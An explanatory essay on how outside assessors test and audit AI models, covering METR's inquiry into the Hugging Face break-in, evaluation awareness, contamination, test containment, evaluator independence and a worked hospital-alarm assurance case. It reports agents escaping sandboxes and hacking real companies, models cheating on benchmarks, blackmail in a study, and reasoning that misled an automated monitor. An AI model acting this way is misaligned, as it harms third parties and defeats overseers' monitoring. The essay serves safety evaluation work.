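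The researchers had seven agreed questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. The researchers were not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and they did not study how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted investigators to look for the particular reinforcement learning runs behind such behaviour, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

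The researchers couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own staff couldn't use it either. The researchers could request data from OpenAI but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had over a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

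In other respects the access was generous. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth, and the visitors used about $400,000 of free computing. None of the three access levels fits this arrangement well. The visitors had far more information about one event than AL1 offers about a model in general, but they had less than a third of the time AL1 allows and no access to the most important model.

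Because time was short, the three people had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. To read all the transcripts themselves in six days, they would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens. During the first two visits, they thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a stage in the agents' work. On the third, they learned that it was an agent that had been giving assignments to the others. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If the inquiry had ended after the two days first planned, the public would have received a different account.

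The extra visits also helped the researchers check whether they had the whole record. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added a larger set of every transcript in the period that mentioned the place where the agents left their messages. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript where an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Both datasets came from OpenAI, so this check was better at finding accidental gaps than a consistent effort to deceive.

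Narrow questions can also leave out important parts of an incident. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. A reader who knows that METR investigated could easily assume that it had examined the breach too.

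### What access can cost

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture, and that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model. An assessor who finds a reliable way around a safety filter has produced something criminals would want. A dishonest assessor could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Someone who assesses several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

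Giving an assessor access to training data or logs raises privacy concerns. Access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to prepare the data, supervise visitors and answer questions, often just before a release.

How much extra risk an assessor brings depends on what others can already do. Goyal and colleagues point out that people with ordinary paid access have extracted training text from models and trained cheaper models to imitate them. An assessor who signs a contract and sends prompts to a public model adds little to this risk. The argument doesn't cover weights, activations or unreleased models, which customers never see. Copied weights are a special case because a developer can't recover them by closing an account.

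Charnock and colleagues think leaks by assessors are unlikely and that existing safeguards could handle most of the remaining risk, so they consider AL2 feasible for the leading companies today. This seems reasonable for fine-tuning and word probabilities, since companies have offered both to outsiders before. There is less evidence that AL3 is feasible, because nobody had tried it on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote.

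### Inspecting without taking anything away

The simplest safeguard is on-site review, in which assessors read documents and logs in a supervised room and leave with only their notes. Other industries routinely use it, along with escorts, background checks and records of who opened what. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now at the AI Now Institute, told The Indian Express that if inspectors can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also protect their designs, they can get it to AI. The comparison is fair on secrecy, but an aircraft maker can't sell its aircraft without a regulator's approval, while most outside assessments of AI models are voluntary. An AI developer can therefore refuse terms that an aircraft maker has to accept.

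On-site review also makes assessors depend on the developer's tools. METR's researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they analysed the logs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Assessors could avoid some of these problems if they could bring their own software.

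A second option is a controlled interface. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the assessor sends commands to read activations or fine-tune the model. The developer can limit each account to what the work requires, record every command and close the account on an agreed date. But the assessor has to trust that the commands reach the right model and that the results are genuine. Goyal and colleagues' second task shows that internal signals can reveal a swapped answer, but the developer in that experiment did not forge the signals to match.

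Secure computing is meant to reduce this need for trust on both sides. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. An audit inside one could work as follows:

1. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the assessor loads the test.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, which both sides can check.
3. The test runs on the model inside the enclave.
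4. Only the result that both sides agreed to release comes out.

A sealed hardware enclave hides the weights from the assessor and the test questions from the developer, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. A zero-knowledge proof has a similar purpose but relies on mathematics instead of hardware. It lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues caution that these methods need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large models. Enclaves can also be awkward to use because all parties have to be online at the same time.

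Even if the engineering improves, these methods will suit some audits better than others. They are ideal for measuring the fairness gap, since both sides can agree in advance on the queries, the formula and the single number to release. They would have suited METR's inquiry poorly, because its researchers found out what to ask by reading, and they changed their minds on the last visit. An enclave that released only results agreed on the first day would have given them answers to the wrong questions.

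### Where arms control stops being a guide

Arms inspectors faced the same conflict between checking and secrecy, and sometimes solved it by measuring an object from the outside. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. With a measurement like this, inspectors can learn what they need to know without requiring the owner to hand over the design.

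The closest equivalent for software is the hash of a file. An assessor can use one to check that the weights in an enclave match the weights a hospital is running, without learning anything about the design. But a hash only identifies a file, as a serial number identifies a missile, so the assessor still has to find out what the file does.

No reading taken from a set of weights would answer that question. Help Net Security points out that nobody can tell by inspecting a military model's weights and code whether it would make a conflict worse, or obey a launch order that it should refuse. The missile inspectors also knew what reading to expect from a banned missile, whereas nobody has an agreed standard for recognising a deceptive model. Probes are the closest equivalent to a neutron detector, but Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies, and Taylor and colleagues' probes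 gave false alarms when harmless models used too many double negatives.

Training does leave physical traces, such as chips and electricity use. Help Net Security suggests that countries could start by monitoring the computing power that each uses for military AI, much as inspectors now monitor nuclear material. This could reveal a large undeclared training run. It would be of little use for checking how a model behaves, because a small amount of further training can change behaviour substantially. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the original model. A developer can also fine-tune a model the day after an inspection, whereas an SS-25 missile can't become an SS-20 overnight. Inspectors would have to return and check the model's hash to know that it had changed.

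## What makes a controlled test believable?

An inspector can compare hashes to confirm that a hospital is running the weights an assessor tested, but the test itself may still be misleading. The model may have had different tools or safeguards than it has in the hospital, seen the questions during training, or behaved differently because it recognised a test. Some tests in 2026 were also dangerous, because models broke into the systems of companies that had no part in the testing.

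### The same version, tools and safeguards

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so outsiders may test a version that no customer will use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as final release candidates. Results from an early checkpoint are only indirect evidence about the released model.

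Ordinary tests may not detect a change that matters. Anthropic trained two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model, one with extra training on impossible tasks, where the model scored well only if it accepted failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on Anthropic's tests of behaviour, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic chose this version because employees found it much more useful. Mythos 5 later behaved worse than Anthropic's newer models, and the company now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

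Safeguards can change the result even more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during a hacking test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Testers therefore have to turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do, but leave them on to find out how the product behaves. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

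Developers also use a system when they run their own experiments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without the product's protections, so even perfect tests of the product would not have shown how those agents would behave.

Even a well-matched test goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors attach conditions to each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They want major changes and serious incidents to trigger a new review, with automated monitoring between reviews.

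### Questions the model has not seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. It can spoil scores on SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of programming ability. The test contains 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and automatic checks test whether the repair works. The projects are public, so the original repairs are too and could be in the training data.

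In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of a programming benchmark and reported that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty checks that reject correct repairs. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of programming ability.

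These two faults make each other worse. The faulty checks affect about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. They may reject a correct but unusual repair, but they will accept the original repair from a model that has memorised it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorisation.

An assessor can check for contamination by writing new questions after the model's training cutoff. Suppose the model gets 80 per cent of the old questions right and 55 per cent of the new ones. The gap might come from memory, but the new questions might also be harder. The assessor can then give both sets to an older model that was trained before anyone published either. If that model does equally well on both, memory is the more likely explanation.

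An agent can also find the answers during the test. OpenAI says most cheating by its models consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites or in the history of a code project. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, most agents already had the right answers without solving the tasks, because they could work them out from the benchmark's published code. An assessor who saw only their scores would have overestimated their skill, so assessors need transcripts as well as scores.

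### Conditions that resemble use

A test can use new questions and still be easier than the work the model will do in service. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, sold a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. At the threshold examined, the model would have raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, with only about one alert in eight correct, and still missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis.

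Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but the timing of the scores also matters. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, so a test that includes the later scores gives it credit for information doctors already had.

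The Michigan researchers needed only the model's scores, their own hospital's records and a definition of sepsis that the vendor had not chosen; they didn't need to see how the model worked. According to the medical news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Training on local data may well make the model more accurate, but each hospital then has a different model, and neither Epic's figures nor Michigan's apply to it directly.

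Conditions of use are harder to reproduce for a general-purpose model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond its specific settings. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for example, had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. When Mythos 5 encountered those conditions by accident, it attacked real companies.

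### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two kinds apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem for an assessor if it changes what the model does. In a variant of the blackmail study by Lynch and colleagues, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

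Anthropic found something close to the opposite in 2026. It built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as actors or bots.

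The results may differ because blackmail looks like the wrong answer in a test, while hacking looks like the right answer in a hacking exercise. Whatever the reason, awareness of being tested can raise or lower a measured rate, so an assessor can't apply a standard correction. Anthropic also points out that its models were right that the exercise was a simulation, so it doesn't know how often they would do the same in a real situation.

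A model's written account of its situation is also unreliable evidence of what it has recognised. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems, its reasoning repeatedly called them simulated, and in July 2026 Anthropic accepted this as the explanation. It withdrew that view in September after further experiments. Researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, which recognised a real system much more often. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own account of them.

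The same reasoning misled an automated monitor. An AI model that Anthropic uses to look for reckless behaviour in transcripts flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the attack. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. An assessor can run a monitor with and without the written reasoning and examine any transcript where the flags differ.

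Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but it helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading, but the checklist helps only if OpenAI's answers are true.

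Researchers with white-box access can try to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025, about 13 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal features linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that the ordinary test results were too favourable, although suppressing a feature can also disturb the model in other ways.

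Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, believes developers are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models think nobody is watching. Anthropic's exercise gives some reason to think the trend is not uniform, since the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were simulated. But the exercise covers only one kind of situation, and its automated auditor sometimes writes messages that sound like a language model, which may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

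### Keeping the test contained

A test of hacking ability can harm people outside the test, because testers turn off the model's safeguards and instruct it to attack something. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment before they broke into Hugging Face. In other cases, the test environment was already open to the outside.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the answer, and in one exercise the invented target had the same name as a real company. Three models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

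Similar incidents occurred in the same contractor's tests of other developers' models. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site's name matched an invented one. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a configuration error and Fortune (2026) traces to Irregular. Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report that Willison (2026) cites. Developers use outside testers partly to get independent evidence, but when four developers use the same contractor, one mistake by that contractor can affect all four.

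In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It named the permitted targets but didn't say how the agents were allowed to use the internet, and models from two developers took 19 unsanctioned actions or sets of actions. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

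Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describe what the two companies changed.

| Weakness | What happened | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no known solution | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another | Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution; OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken |
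| False or incomplete instructions | Models read that they had no internet access when they did, or didn't know what was off limits | Anthropic wants every prompt to list permitted targets and actions, and to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" |
| Isolation that nobody had checked properly | Irregular's exercises had an open connection | Testers check the connection before every evaluation, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision |
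| No live monitoring | OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitors were running on the test | Both companies now use live monitoring for high-risk tests |
| Slow response to warnings | OpenAI's staff did not stop the test | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes |

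The last weakness would have mattered even with good monitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Another team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the people who handled the later warnings did not understand how significant this was.

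A leak also spoils the measurement. A test of whether a model can break into one simulated network no longer measures that ability if the model goes outside the network or finds the answer online. The impossible tasks create a similar problem, because after a certain point they measure how far a model will go when it can't succeed. That is worth knowing, but testers should study it on purpose and in a sealed environment. Anthropic has now added such a test to its pre-release checks.

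Better containment may make tests less realistic. A prompt that lists exact limits is a strong hint that the model is in an exercise, and an agent without internet access can't work as a real attacker would. A simulated internet solves part of this problem if the model can't easily recognise it as fake.

### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

Anthropic's search for incidents shows why outside scrutiny helps. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outside readers can also catch smaller errors. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, the isolated test environment, but its own chart shows a rate of 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and 70 per cent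 for the older Sonnet 4.6.

An outsider who depends on the developer for money may be reluctant to report such things. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron and earned millions in consulting fees from it. They propose that each leading AI company pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. This would stop a company from rewarding a favourable verdict, although the assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole. Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

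Evaluators can depend on AI companies in ways other than direct payment. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their products. METR says that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Accenture, which Anthropic chose for its embedded evaluations, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools. The two companies did not mention this possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

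A developer can also limit an assessment by giving the assessor little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got four days. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The choice of questions and the right to publish matter just as much. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope when problems emerge, whereas METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident had to follow questions agreed in advance. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer has good reason to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but a communications team also has to protect the company's reputation. Readers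 can't tell why something was removed unless the assessor can at least say what kind of information is missing.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. After its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with METR in October. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the METR arrangement gives METR's staff office space, hardware and internal tools, and that Anthropic told employees to share information with them, except for certain categories, such as model design. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an extendable eight-week agreement.

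Contact with outside evaluators was disputed at OpenAI. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found some of them had used disappearing messages with that person. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

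The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. All three had warned that new designs could make AI systems harder to monitor, and they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict outside oversight.

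The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff may now be more cautious with evaluators, who depend on them to explain logs and point out what is missing. Clear written rules about what staff may share would reduce this risk and make it easier to show that someone had broken them.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of an earlier trial at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. In three weeks they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its products' safeguards, but the evaluators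 had not checked the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. The trial is good evidence that inside access helps evaluators find faults, but it gave outsiders little they could check.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

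- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
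- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the earlier trial. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a deletion affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

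The blogger thinks the partners are credible and the work useful, but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

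## How is the evidence combined, and what do current rules demand?

Apollo Research has organised its assessment of OpenAI around four claims, which thezvi quotes: training did not give the models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, the models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that it had never attempted sabotage. An assurance case should show such dependencies, which a list of test results does not.

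### A worked case: filtering hospital alarms

Suppose a hospital's bedside monitors sound so many false alarms that nurses have begun to ignore them. The hospital wants to install a trained network that receives each alarm with the patient's heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and either sends the alarm to a nurse's phone or holds it back. The filter's worst possible error is to hold back an alarm for a patient who needs urgent treatment.

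Bloomfield and Rushby build assurance cases from five kinds of step, and the hospital's case needs all of them:

1. Make the claim concrete. "The filter is safe" is too vague to test. The hospital claims instead that, on its adult wards, version 3 of the filter holds back fewer than 1 in 200 urgent alarms. It chose this limit because its nurses currently miss about 1 in 50.
2. Split the claim into smaller ones. Together they have to guarantee the main claim, or the argument has a gap.
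3. Attach evidence to each smaller claim.
4. Justify the move from what someone measured to what the hospital needs to know. The testers measured that the filter held back 1 of 1,200 recorded urgent alarms. The hospital needs to know how often it will do so on the wards, which follows only if the recordings resemble the wards and the labels are right.
5. Do the calculation. One failure in 1,200 independent tests gives an upper limit of about 4.7/1,200, or 0.4 per cent, which is below 1 in 200.

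Anyone can then attach a doubt, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater, to any part of the argument. Before the case is finished, its writers must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In normal use, the filter holds back fewer than 1 in 200 urgent alarms | It held back 1 of 1,200, each from a different patient whose data was not used in training | Do the labels show which alarms were urgent? | Two doctors labelled every alarm from the treatment records |
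| It stays within the limit when sensors come loose | It met the limit in simulations with up to 60 seconds of signal missing | Real loose sensors may produce different signals | Still open, because the team has only 40 real recordings |
| A nurse gets every alarm with blood oxygen below 80 per cent, whatever the filter decides | Tests of a fixed rule that bypasses the filter | The rule runs on the filter's computer and could crash with it | Engineers moved the rule to the bedside monitor |
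| If the filter gets worse, staff will notice within a month | A nurse reviews 200 held-back alarms a month | The sample may be too small | Staff also check the alarms of every patient who needed emergency treatment |

A random sample of held-back alarms can miss a serious deterioration in the filter. Suppose the filter holds back 5 of the month's 100 urgent alarms, ten times the limit. Those five are among 8,000 held-back alarms, so a random sample of 200 has only about a 12 per cent chance of including any of them. Tracing back from the patients who needed emergency treatment should find most of the five.

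A doubt can also concern how the writers split the claim. For example, the filter might correctly pass an alarm that the hospital's wireless network then loses. None of the four smaller claims covers this, and neither does the main claim, which mentions only alarms that the filter holds back. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems often fail because somebody drew the boundary around the equipment or the algorithm and left out the service people depend on. The hospital should probably widen its claim to cover alarms that never reach a nurse.

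### How one weak link affects the whole case

The doctors labelled an alarm as urgent if the records showed that the patient received urgent treatment. But the hospital bought the filter because nurses were ignoring alarms. If a nurse ignored an alarm for a real emergency, the patient may not have been treated at the time, and the doctors would then have labelled the alarm as false.

Suppose there were 300 such alarms, and the filter held back 30 of them. It would then have held back 31 of 1,500 urgent alarms in total, or 2.1 per cent, about four times the limit. The testers counted correctly, but their result doesn't support the claim. The fault resembles the one in the pneumonia records, where intensive care made patients with asthma look low-risk.

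The bad labels also affect the rest of the case. The filter was trained on them, so it may hold back the alarms that nurses tend to ignore. The testers used them to score the loose-sensor simulations. The monthly check starts from patients who received emergency treatment, so it may miss the same people.

If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the four smaller claims, the doubts add up to at most 20 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 80 per cent confident that all four are true. If confidence in one claim falls to 50 per cent, confidence in all four can't be higher than 50 per cent, however good the other evidence is. Running another 10,000 tests with the same labels wouldn't help. The hospital would need doctors to relabel a sample, using the raw signals and the patients' later condition, without seeing what the nurses did.

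### When a change voids the case

The conditions that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach to each finding include the model version, the safety settings and the form of deployment. For the alarm filter, different changes would void different parts of the case:

- If the developer retrains the filter, the test and simulation results lapse. The evidence about the fixed oxygen rule remains valid, because the rule hasn't changed.
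- If the maker of the bedside monitors changes how they smooth the signal, the recordings may no longer resemble the wards, even though the filter's weights are identical.
- If the hospital installs the filter on a children's ward, almost everything lapses. Children have different normal heart rates, and none of them were in the data.

A well-organised case saves work because the assessor can see which evidence to replace. Deciding what counts as a large change is hard. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate. In their scheme, things that change slowly, such as a company's management, need a review only once or twice a year.

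### Guard the AI component, or assure it?

The fixed oxygen rule is a guard, and the test results are an attempt to assure the network itself. In *Assurance of AI Systems*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat these as the two ends of a spectrum. At the "dependability" end, engineers place no trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler components that they can fully understand. At the "trustworthiness" end, they rely on the AI component because of how its developers built, tested and restricted it. Bloomfield and Rushby think most systems will need some of both but favour guards wherever possible.

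Their main reason is that failure-free testing supports a stronger claim when engineers already have grounds for confidence in the system. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an unfamiliar system that has run without failure has only an even chance of running for the same time again without one. But if conventional methods have made engineers 95 per cent confident that a component has no dangerous faults, then by Bloomfield and Rushby's estimate, n hours without a failure make a further 10n failure-free hours likely. Engineers can also build up the evidence in stages. An aircraft system may need to be reliable for a billion hours over the life of the fleet, but only for about 100,000 hours in its first year, when few copies are flying. Supporting the first-year claim takes about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and the first year's experience then supports the claim for the second.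 A trained network may not get this tenfold benefit, because its engineers lack the understanding that justified the initial confidence.

Guards work best when a simple instrument can measure the danger. An AI system can fly a drone in any way as long as a conventional navigation system takes over when the drone leaves its permitted airspace. Sometimes designers can change the task to make a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track, for example, doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

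A car in ordinary traffic is much harder to guard. One part of its software perceives the surroundings and builds a model of them, and another chooses what to do. A guard made of conventional software can check each chosen action against that model. But if the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian isn't in the model, and an action that hits them passes the check. A guard with its own AI perception might detect the pedestrian, but then engineers have to assure a second trained network.

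One compromise is a guard that uses radar and conventional software to brake before a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is enough. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and in tests, existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Simple guards also react late and abruptly. However, a car about to crash has only a few useful options, mainly braking and swerving, so a guard may not need to identify how the danger arose.

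Using two different AI systems helps only to the extent that they fail in different situations, and language models often make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody can verify by testing that two systems fail independently. They also see little reason to expect independent failures, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a design modelled on nuclear power stations, which have a normal control system, a second system that keeps the reactor within safe limits, and a thoroughly assured shutdown system. In a car, an AI safety system with separate perception would handle most of the main system's mistakes smoothly. The assured emergency brake would then act rarely enough for passengers to tolerate its harshness. They also suggest several simple backups for different conditions, such as radar for traffic jams and longer-range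 cameras with conventional software for motorways. An assured detector would choose between them.

This is a sensible design, but it ultimately depends on an assured backup, which language models often lack. A guard that checks an AI system's decisions for racial bias may itself need AI to identify each applicant's group. The exceptions are tasks where conventional software can check the finished product, such as a timetable or a piece of code, so it doesn't matter how the model produced it.

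The alarm filter is somewhere between a drone and a car. Its guard needs no AI but covers only patients whose oxygen is dangerously low. A patient slowly getting worse with normal oxygen depends entirely on the network, so the hospital must assure the network as well.

### What the rules require

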